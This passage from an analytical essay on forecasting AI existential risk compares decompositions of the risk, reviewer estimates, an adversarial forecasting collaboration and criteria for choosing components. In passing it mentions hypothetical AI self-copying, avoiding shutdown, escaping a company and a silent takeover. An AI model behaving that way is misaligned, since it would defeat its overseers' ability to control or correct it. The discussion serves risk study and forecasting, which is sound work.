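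This is weak evidence that the choice of components matters less than who is answering. It involves only two people, and Soares wrote his comments because he disagreed with Carlsmith. He also gave his figures for the longer version off the cuff, with the 77% fresh in his mind. Most importantly, the two versions are similar, since one mostly merges the other's premises. A fairer comparison would include something very different, such as the survival stories or a two-part argument that Carlsmith floated in his exchange with Soares. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* records that argument, whose two parts are the probability of AGI by 2070 and the probability that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what would follow.

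Structure seems to have had a larger effect in Kokotajlo's case. His six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and one of his objections to the report was the multiple-stage fallacy. Some of the 21-point gap may come from routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, and some from a correction for overly moderate answers.

The reviewers' figures are also hard to compare with one another. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers for rough probabilities on "imprecisely operationalized claims" (*Alignment report reviewer questions*), so some of the apparent disagreement may come from reading the premises differently. Aschenbrenner and the anonymous reviewer in the table gave very different probabilities for the fourth premise (65% and 10%) and the fifth (20% and 90%), but multiplying each reviewer's two figures gives similar results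 (13% and 9%). They roughly agree on how likely trouble is to grow into a permanent loss of power, and differ on the stage at which humanity is most likely to stop it. The table could also understate disagreement, because four reviewers gave the incentives premise exactly 80%, as Carlsmith had, and may have anchored on his figure.

The three reviewers with the highest overall estimates (Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland) were also the ones who objected that Carlsmith's structure made the risk look too low. This fits the idea that people judge a decomposition by its answer. But someone who sees many routes to disaster would have good reason both to give a high estimate and to think that a single chain misses some of them.

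### Eight weeks of argument

If disagreement came mainly from people never having considered each other's components, long discussion should reduce it. The adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023 was a reasonable test of this. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

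The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't what had changed their minds.

The participants estimated how each possible answer to their proposed cruxes would change their forecasts, which let Rosenberg and colleagues calculate how much each crux should be expected to narrow the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. But for the median pair of participants, one of the top cruxes would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly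 5%.

Identifiable components could still account for some of the remaining 95% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a single question is unlikely to settle a large disagreement, since if one could, the two sides would probably disagree less already. They also looked mainly at events before 2030, and they couldn't estimate the combined effect of several cruxes because they didn't know how the answers to different questions would be related.

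The longer-term answers show more clearly where the groups disagree. Both expected AI to beat human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. If catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's estimate of the risk by that probability gives a rough chance of catastrophe once it exists, about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Almost all of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The sceptics expected that around 2450 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the concerned group expected this in 2045.

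The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less on a broader question over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being.

Rosenberg and colleagues link the remaining gap to differences in worldview. Many sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species such as humans arrives, less intelligent ones have often gone extinct. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. These general assumptions can affect both the choice of components and the numbers assigned to them. The project never assigned people a decomposition, so it can't show how much either effect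 matters.

### Fixing the components first

The simplest protection against forking paths is preregistration, which means committing to a method before seeing the results. In *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, Rubin (2017) considers preregistration, sensitivity analysis and two changes to how researchers test for significance. An AI forecaster could preregister by publishing the components, their exact definitions and the formula for combining them before making any estimates.

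Preregistering the list of components would stop people from adding a step because the total looked too high. It protects forecasters less than statisticians, who can preregister before the data exist, because forecasters already know their own opinions about AI and can guess roughly what total a list will give. It would help more if somebody else chose the components, especially somebody with a different view of the risk.

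A stronger test would randomly assign people to different decompositions of the same question. One group might estimate Carlsmith's premises, another the four survival stories, and a third the two-part argument about AGI and Yudkowsky, all using the same date and definition of catastrophe. A large difference between the groups' typical answers would then show the effect of the decomposition.

Such a study would need about 115 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a decomposition that doubled the typical answer. This assumes that the study compares the logarithms of the groups' estimates, and that those estimates vary as much as the reviewers' did, excluding the two below 0.001%. With 11 people in each group, as in the adversarial collaboration, the study could reliably detect only an effect of about tenfold or more. Asking everyone for a direct estimate first would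 reduce the numbers needed, because researchers could measure how far each decomposition moved people, but it would also give participants a conclusion to defend.

### Reporting every reasonable version

Researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams can do a multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible version of an analysis and report all the results. Silberzahn and colleagues recommend this, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. For example, readers could see from Auspurg and Brüderl's 84 versions that the reported effect depended on a few unusual choices.

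For AI risk, an analyst might list four choices: whether to treat incentives as a separate premise, whether to merge the last three premises, whether to start from disaster or survival, and whether to include a residual category. With two options each, these choices give 16 versions. Dung's pair of bounds is a small example with two versions, one for each side.

A statistician can run all the versions on the same data, but a forecaster has to supply new probabilities for each. By the sixteenth version, they'll remember the first and will probably try to make the answers match. Giving different versions to different people avoids this, though it again requires a lot of people. A preferred conclusion can also influence the decision about which versions are reasonable. Soares's list of three requirements for survival is a good test case, since Carlsmith thought humanity might survive without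 all of them. An analyst who leaves it out should say so and report what it would have added.

Forecasts from people who divided the possibilities differently can still be combined into a single figure. Forcing everyone into the same categories can waste what they know, so *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, a 2009 paper by Robert Bordley, gives a method for updating a client's beliefs from experts who each use their own categories. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* extends simple averaging to people who assess only the events they feel able to judge and whose answers may contradict one another.

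In an invented example, one expert gives a 4% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI and a 6% chance of catastrophe from human misuse, and the two can't both happen. Another expert doesn't separate them and gives 20% for any AI catastrophe. One way to combine the answers is to find the coherent probabilities closest to all three figures. Minimising the sum of the squared changes gives 7.3% for misalignment, 9.3% for misuse and 16.7% for the total. Each figure moves by 3.3 points, which is a measure of how badly the two experts conflict. The calculation doesn't show which expert is closer to the truth, and if both have overlooked the same danger, the combined answer will omit it too.

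### Why simulation isn't a substitute

As with timeline models, simulating many input values doesn't test the choice of components. For example, in an entry to the Future Fund's 2022 essay contest on AI risk, the author surveyed 42 people about a version of Carlsmith's premises and ran simulations based on the spread of their answers. The essay's best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, well below most of the individual estimates, and it concluded that the risk is probably below 3%.

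Much of the reduction comes from reporting a typical result of multiplying uncertain numbers instead of the average. Suppose each of six premises is equally likely to deserve a probability of 30% or 90%. In the middle case, three are low and three are high, and the product is 2.0%. But the average over all cases is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, because a few combinations of mostly high premises raise it. A person deciding how much to worry needs the average. If we think a coin is equally likely to have a 2% or a 10% chance of landing heads, we should give heads a probability of 6%.

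The model's structure determines which way the typical result moves. Suppose survival requires six things, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. In the middle case, with three at each probability, humanity has a 2.0% chance of survival, and the same reasoning would imply that we probably live in a world where doom is 98% likely. A commenter on the essay objected that a model with many routes to disaster would have given a much higher risk. The author replied that the essay had treated the structure as fixed, and that uncertainty about structure deserved its own essay.

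Simulations can also ignore how each person's answers are related. Nine reviewers in the table gave figures for all six premises, and the average of their products is 11.2%. If a simulation drew each premise's probability separately from those nine reviewers' answers, its average would be 5.6%. People who give one premise a high probability tend to give the others high probabilities too, and separate draws break up those combinations.

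In 2023 a project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built with the modelling program Analytica. Its builders started from Carlsmith's figures and widened the uncertainty about each. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the average hardly moved, which showed that the apparent fall in risk was an illusion. They sampled the probabilities of the premises independently, which they acknowledged was unrealistic.

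Unlike the essay, the Analytica model lets users combine Carlsmith's chain of six premises with broader comparisons, such as how often new species have displaced older ones or how often past predictions of catastrophe have been wrong. The user decides how strongly each comparison supports an AI catastrophe and how much weight to give it relative to the premises. Participants in a later workshop recommended giving the comparisons as much weight as the premises, which was more than the default. Several also wanted to split the third premise in two, and some thought it was odd to require a trillion dollars of damage as a stage in a takeover that might be silent.

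The builders wanted to add a second detailed model in which survival has several requirements, but the published version contained only Carlsmith's. The rest of the structural variation therefore depends on weights that users choose, so a user who already has a conclusion in mind can choose weights that produce it.

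## Whether there is a right way to choose the components

A forecaster who reports several decompositions still needs a reason to include some and leave others out. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed criteria that might provide that reason, and five apply to AI forecasts. By these criteria, the components should be easier to estimate than the whole, depend little on one another, belong to well-chosen sets of past cases, match separate causal mechanisms, and use concepts with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor's stages of diffusion and the research milestones in *AI 2027* are a good test case because a useful criterion should give some reason to prefer one set to the other.

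### Components that are easier to estimate than the whole

Splitting an estimate into components is unlikely to help if people guess each component as badly as they would guess the whole. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) therefore set three conditions for multiplying components together. The whole should be hard to estimate, and people should be able to estimate each component with a smaller relative error than the whole. The errors also shouldn't be strongly correlated, as they would be if someone who guessed too high on one component tended to guess too high on the rest.

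They tested the method on 280 people who answered advertisements in a university newspaper. Some guessed quantities directly, while others worked through a set of components. The table gives the average factor by which each group's answers were too high or too low.

| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | Correct answer | Direct guesses | Estimates from components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
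| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
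| Bushels of wheat grown per year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved the estimates of five of the six large numbers, and three of those gains were statistically significant. The median gain was about fourfold, calculated by dividing one error factor by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as roughly 20-fold because they subtracted the factors instead. Decomposition worsened the estimates of three of the four smaller numbers, and the estimate of Argentine immigration became almost ten times less accurate. People disagreed about the components of that estimate as much as they did about the total, so splitting it gave them nothing easier to estimate.

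Later reviews also report gains. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, cite a 2001 review by MacGregor in which decomposition cut errors by 42% under high uncertainty, based on 15 tests from three studies. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016) reports a 35% reduction. But participants in the 1994 experiment estimated quantities found in almanacs, not the probability of something that had never happened. MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that people overestimate very small numbers, just as they underestimate very large ones, but all the extreme quantities they tested were large.

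The condition about correlated errors matters more than it may seem. Suppose an estimate is the product of four factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2, so that about two thirds of guesses fall between half and double the true value. Errors in a product add up on a logarithmic scale. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in each factor's logarithm, and ρ the correlation between any two of those errors. For a product of n factors, the standard deviation is then:

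σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With four independent factors, the square root is 2, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 2², or 4. With a correlation of 0.5, the square root is about 3.16 and the uncertainty is a factor of about 9. With perfectly correlated errors, it is a factor of 16. If a forecaster's direct guess would be uncertain by a factor of 6, this decomposition reduces the uncertainty when the errors are independent but increases it when their correlation is above about 0.22. Correlated errors are quite likely in AI forecasts, since someone who is too optimistic about one safeguard will probably be too optimistic about others.

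Errors tend to partly cancel when the components are alternative cases rather than steps in a chain. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* used students' answers about a related event to split each question into cases, such as B with A and B without A. The chance of B is then an average of its chances in the two cases, weighted by the chance of each case. If A has a 50% chance and the two estimates for B have independent errors of 10 percentage points (invented numbers), their average has an error of about 7 points. The paper attributes the students' better accuracy partly to such a reduction in random error. Splitting the future into cases may therefore work better than adding steps to a chain.

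There is no general rule for how many cases to use. More cases can make the split more informative, but the forecaster has more probabilities to estimate and may estimate each less precisely. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) models this trade-off and finds that, depending on the circumstances, splitting a question may always help, never help, or help only when the number of cases is near a certain value.

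The stages of diffusion seem easier to estimate than the research milestones. Historians have records of how slowly factories adopted electricity, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland relied substantially on intuition for the gaps between milestones. How much AI speeds up research also affects every gap, so errors about the gaps are probably correlated. But the historical records help only if firms respond to AI as they did to earlier technologies. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the method, advises using decomposition only when people can estimate the components more accurately or more confidently than the whole. With a new technology, a familiar component may make a forecaster more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

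### Components with few links between them

Two events are conditionally independent, given a third, if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other once you know about the third. In the 1980s Judea Pearl and other computer scientists built Bayesian networks on this idea, which are diagrams that show which events depend directly on which others. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice 2024) lists seven criteria for choosing causal variables from the philosopher James Woodward. One of them is a related requirement called the causal Markov condition. Roughly, once you know a variable's direct causes, you can learn more about it only from its effects.

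A forecast takes much less work when there are few links between its events. A complete description of six yes-or-no events requires 63 probabilities, because there are 64 possible combinations and their probabilities must add up to 1. If each event depends only on the one before it, 11 probabilities are enough. The forecaster also has less to imagine, since estimating the sixth event means supposing only that the fifth has happened, without working out what they would have learned from all the earlier ones.

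The stages of diffusion form a simple chain like this if new methods affect adoption only through the products that companies make from them. Research milestones fit this pattern less well. A forecaster who saw AI pass one milestone sooner than expected should usually expect it to reach the next one sooner too, because the same speedup in research affects both. The forecaster can account for this by estimating the speedup first and then the gaps between milestones for each possible speedup, much as Carlsmith suggested turning common causes into premises. The criterion can therefore help a forecaster improve either decomposition, but it is only a modest reason to choose one over the other.

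A component that accounts for much of the dependence between other components is often very hard to estimate. For example, "Civilisation responds competently to AI" would explain much of the dependence between Carlsmith's later premises, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

A forecaster can also make components independent just by redefining them. Suppose a safety method has a 50% chance of working on today's AI systems, and an 80% chance of giving the same result, success or failure, on much stronger ones (both numbers are invented). Success today then raises the chance of success on stronger systems from 50% to 80%, so the two are not independent. If the forecaster replaces "the method works on stronger systems" with "the two results match", the components become independent, because a match has an 80% chance whether or not the method works today. The forecaster has learned nothing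 about safety from this change, and the new component is harder to compare with past cases.

### Components with a good set of past cases

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer estimating whether a 60-year-old smoker will die this year should use figures for 60-year-old smokers, if those figures cover enough people, rather than figures for everyone. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, proposed that the class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the probability.

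*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses a well-known example to show why choosing a class is hard. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. The crowd included ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine whether to use the scouts or the Canadians, because neither group contains the other. Reichenbach thought the only remedy was to learn more about people who belong to both.

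In this version, the numbers settle whether Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only ten people paid in total. Somebody must have been counted twice, and only Alfred could have been. He certainly paid, so the right probability that he didn't is zero, which is lower than the figure from any of the three classes. Other numbers would have left the question open, but the example shows that the probability for a case in the overlap of two classes needn't fall between the probabilities for those classes.

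AI is in a similar position. It may require firms to reorganise, as electricity did, but it can reach millions of users in weeks, as other software can. It may also be the first technology that could do much of the reorganising itself, so its rate of adoption could fall outside the range these precedents suggest. Choosing a narrower class doesn't solve this, because the narrowest class contains only AI. Even classes with a few members give only rough estimates. If 30% of past cases went a certain way, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points with 100 cases and more than 14 with ten.

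A forecaster also cannot confirm that a class is homogeneous. As Roth and Tolbert point out, Salmon's requirement covers every possible way of dividing the cases, and a forecaster with a finite amount of data cannot check them all. The forecaster can still discover that a class is not homogeneous, for example by finding that technologies that force firms to reorganise spread more slowly than the rest.

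In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects every useful account of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. Someone who takes probabilities to measure the strength of evidence or a physical tendency still has to decide which facts about Alfred to consider. Treating probabilities purely as personal opinions avoids the problem, but leaves no guidance on which opinions to hold. Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. Alfred has one probability of having paid given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, but he needn't also have an unconditional one. By that reasoning, a probability for AI adoption is always relative to some description of AI.

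Past cases can still improve forecasts. Green and colleagues report a study in which experts forecast how people would act in conflicts. When experts could name at least two similar conflicts and knew the closest one from direct experience, forecasts based on their analogies were right 60% of the time, compared with 32% for experts' unaided judgement. Some of the difference may be due to which experts could think of good analogies, or for which conflicts, rather than to the use of analogies.

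Roth and Tolbert also show that the problem gets easier when somebody makes many predictions. Suppose two models give very different risks of readmission for thousands of hospital patients. The patients on whom they disagree form a reference class. The share of them who return to hospital will show that at least one model is wrong and how to correct it, but this test isn't possible with two forecasts of a single event.

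Forecasters have a reason to prefer components that describe many similar events, because they can correct their estimates as results come in. They can do this for AI adoption, since thousands of firms will decide whether to use AI, but not for the arrival of the first superhuman coder, which can happen only once. The stages of diffusion are better by this standard too. But the advantage is smallest for the most dangerous uses of AI, because few similar cases will arise. Very few countries, for example, will ever have to decide whether to let AI run a power grid without human approval.

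### Components that match separate mechanisms

A different approach is to look for boundaries in the system that produces the outcome. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave the example of a building whose rooms have thick walls but contain cubicles with thin partitions. If the temperature varies at first, the cubicles in each room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. Over a few hours you can study each room separately, but over several days you also need to know the average temperatures of the other rooms, though not the temperatures of individual cubicles in them.

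Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only in an aggregate way. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post about his work, quotes his view that this is very common in societies, most obviously in formal organisations. An AI company might be one example. Events in hospitals this month have little effect on its research, but over several years the company depends on total revenue from hospitals and other customers. This supports drawing the boundary between AI companies and everyone else. *AI 2027* comes closer to using that boundary than Narayanan and Kapoor, who separate invention from adoption even when the same company does both.

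The approximation works in the building because a small leak of heat has a small effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that non-linear causes, whose effects are out of proportion to their size, are a problem for Simon's view. If one copy of a dangerous AI system escaped from a company and began copying itself, the leak would be tiny at first but could soon matter more than everything else passing between the company and the outside world.

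Three of Woodward's other criteria also concern mechanisms. He recommends variables that one could change independently of the others, that have unambiguous effects, and whose causal relationships stay stable when background conditions change. *But Where Do the Variables of My Causal Model Come From?* gives total cholesterol as an example of a variable with ambiguous effects. Studies of its effect on heart disease seem to contradict one another because it combines two types, LDL and HDL, that have opposite effects. A diet can raise the total by raising either type, and researchers get consistent results once they measure the two separately.

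The component "AI becomes much better at computer security" has the same fault. Attackers could use better AI to break into power grids, and defenders could use it to repair weaknesses first. Progress could raise or lower the risk depending on which side gains more, so a forecaster needs separate components for attack and defence.

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that the theory of causal explanation Woodward published in 2003 doesn't effectively constrain which variables to use. It concludes that the theory either gives no reason to prefer general explanations to detailed ones or recommends explanations that are far too general. The components of a forecast can also be too general. "Conditions become ripe for an AI catastrophe" is a very reliable sign that a catastrophe will follow, but only because the component assumes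 most of what the forecaster was trying to find out. Woodward's seven criteria are more demanding than the 2003 theory, but they don't specify how much weight each should get.

Rice objects that Woodward's criteria suit only researchers who want causal explanations. He argues that in practice scientists can choose only among variables for which they have data and workable mathematics, a constraint he calls the "tyranny of availability". Even the best available variables may not be the best for understanding the subject. This argument fits AI timelines well. Lifland and Jurkovic could base a forecast on time horizons because METR had measured them. Using those measurements was sensible, but their availability gives no reason to think that AI progress naturally consists of doublings in task length.

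There is some experimental evidence that matching components to causes improves forecasts. For example, the number of road deaths depends on how far people drive, which tends to rise, and on deaths per mile, which tend to fall. *Decomposition by Causal Forces* tested whether forecasting such parts separately helps, using 12 annual series that included car and airline accidents. The paper set two conditions for decomposition, that the causes within each part push in a consistent direction and that forecasters can predict each part fairly accurately. Decomposition cut the typical error by more than half in the nine series that at least partly met these conditions, and made little difference in the other three.

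The researchers had decades of data, so they could check the conditions by forecasting each part for years that had already passed and seeing how well they did. With AI, a forecaster has to decide which mechanisms are separate before seeing how the technology behaves. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about which ones are separate, because they dispute whether AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Advice to divide the question along the boundaries between mechanisms can't settle that disagreement.

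### Concepts that have worked before

The remaining criterion was central to a 2008 online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson wanted forecasts of AI to use concepts that researchers had already tested on other subjects. He took his mainly from the study of innovation and economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. In those terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar events, each followed by much faster growth, and the arrival of machine intelligence might be another.

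Yudkowsky preferred to think in terms of optimisation, meaning how effectively a process searches for ways to achieve something. On that view, natural selection and human thought are both optimisers, and an AI that improves its own design would be a new kind. Hanson objected that few people had tested this concept. Anyone can invent a category that sets AI apart from everything else, and then no past evidence can count against their claims about AI.

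Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that concepts are not neutral, because each is an instruction to group certain things together when making predictions. Someone who uses a single word for humans, farming, industry and self-improving AI has nearly reached a conclusion already. He distinguished grouping things by how they look from grouping them by how they work. You could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people. You could also predict it from the chemistry of hemlock and the human body, even if you had never seen anyone drink it.

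Hanson answered in a comment on the post that everything is new to us at some point, and that we always make sense of new things with concepts learned from old ones. This is true of the hemlock example too, since we learned the chemistry from experience with other molecules. In a comment on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he added that a similarity that seems superficial to one person may be a causal one to someone who knows the right concepts. For example, an economist may see a real mechanism in the growth that followed farming and industry where a computer scientist sees a coincidence.

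Yudkowsky also argued that analogies become less reliable as the cases become more different. In *The Outside View's Domain*, an imaginary dialogue, one speaker says that by watching many people sleep you can learn a lot about how long another person will sleep, less about a cat, and less still about death. Plato asks whether the managers of late software projects will then say that their own project is as different from all others as a cat is from a human. The other speaker replies that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about it. This reply may be fair to the managers, but it gives an outsider no way to tell a real exception from an excuse.

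Judging components by their track record seems to favour the stages of diffusion, because economists have long studied how technologies spread. But well-tested concepts don't always lead to cautious forecasts. Hanson himself used growth data to suggest that another transition like those to farming and industry might cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 15 years to weeks or months. He had evidence of only three such transitions, so the concept of economic growth has a much better record than this use of it.

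Forecasters who only accept concepts with a track record will also reject a new concept when it is first needed. They can reduce this problem by using the new concept to predict smaller events and checking the results. For example, someone who divides the future by research milestones can predict how much AI will speed up particular research projects next year. Accurate predictions would make the milestones more credible, although they wouldn't show what happens once AI does all the research.

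### Why no choice is privileged

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that even a perfect record of past data can't decide which concepts are best. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one examines it by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second statement implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

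Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which terms you start with. If "bleen" is "grue" with blue and green swapped, people who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to mention the date to define green. The redefined safety component, "the results match", works in the same way. It looks artificial if you start with "works today" and "works on stronger systems". But if you start with "works today" and "the results match", you have to combine those two to define "works on stronger systems".

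Goodman proposed preferring words that people have used successfully in many earlier predictions, which is close to what Hanson asked for. His rule excludes "grue", and it would exclude a component such as "technologies spread slowly before 2030 and quickly afterwards" if the date were its only justification. But *AI 2027* gives a causal reason to expect a change, namely that AI will take over the work of improving AI. Goodman's rule favors the older concepts, but it can't show that this reason is wrong.

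Some sciences have a better basis for saying that certain variables are the right ones. Rice discusses the physics of materials, where the philosopher Robert Batterman argues that a theorem about fluctuations shows why certain mid-sized structures are the natural things to describe. Scientists use the same mathematical techniques in biology without a comparable theorem, so Rice is cautious about drawing such conclusions elsewhere, and nobody has such a theorem about AI and society.

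In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues describe their four survival stories as "conceptual engineering", the deliberate design of concepts for a purpose. They consider this division of the future useful for explanation and for guiding action, but not "uniquely correct", and they expect later work to refine or add to it. This position is reasonable, but it means that readers should judge the stories by how well they serve a given purpose. A division that helps governments choose between a research ban and better oversight may still be a poor way to estimate a probability.

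Although no single decomposition is best, some are better than others. Even when criteria conflict, a forecaster can reject any decomposition that is worse than some alternative by at least one criterion and no better by the others. This rules out many decompositions. Sorting disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day leaves two components that are each as hard to estimate as the original question. Splitting the next century into individual years, as in Harms's example, makes a hundred components out of what is mostly one uncertainty, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated. A component that combines attack and defence is worse than two separate ones. "AI transforms the economy by 2040" needlessly mixes inventions that have few precedents with adoption, which has many.

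The stages of diffusion and the research milestones both pass this test. Forecasters have more past cases for the stages of diffusion and can check more of their predictions as they go. The research milestones draw more attention to feedback inside AI companies, which could make those past cases irrelevant. Someone who cares mainly about how AI will affect office work over the next few years has good reason to use the stages of diffusion, and someone worried about a sudden change in the pace of research has good reason to use the milestones.

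Estimating adoption separately in futures with and without strong AGI may be a better way to forecast whether AI will run a country's infrastructure than either of the other decompositions. Splitting the question into alternative cases keeps some random errors from building up. The forecaster still has to estimate the probability of strong AGI, which has hardly any precedent, but the other two decompositions also depend on that probability.
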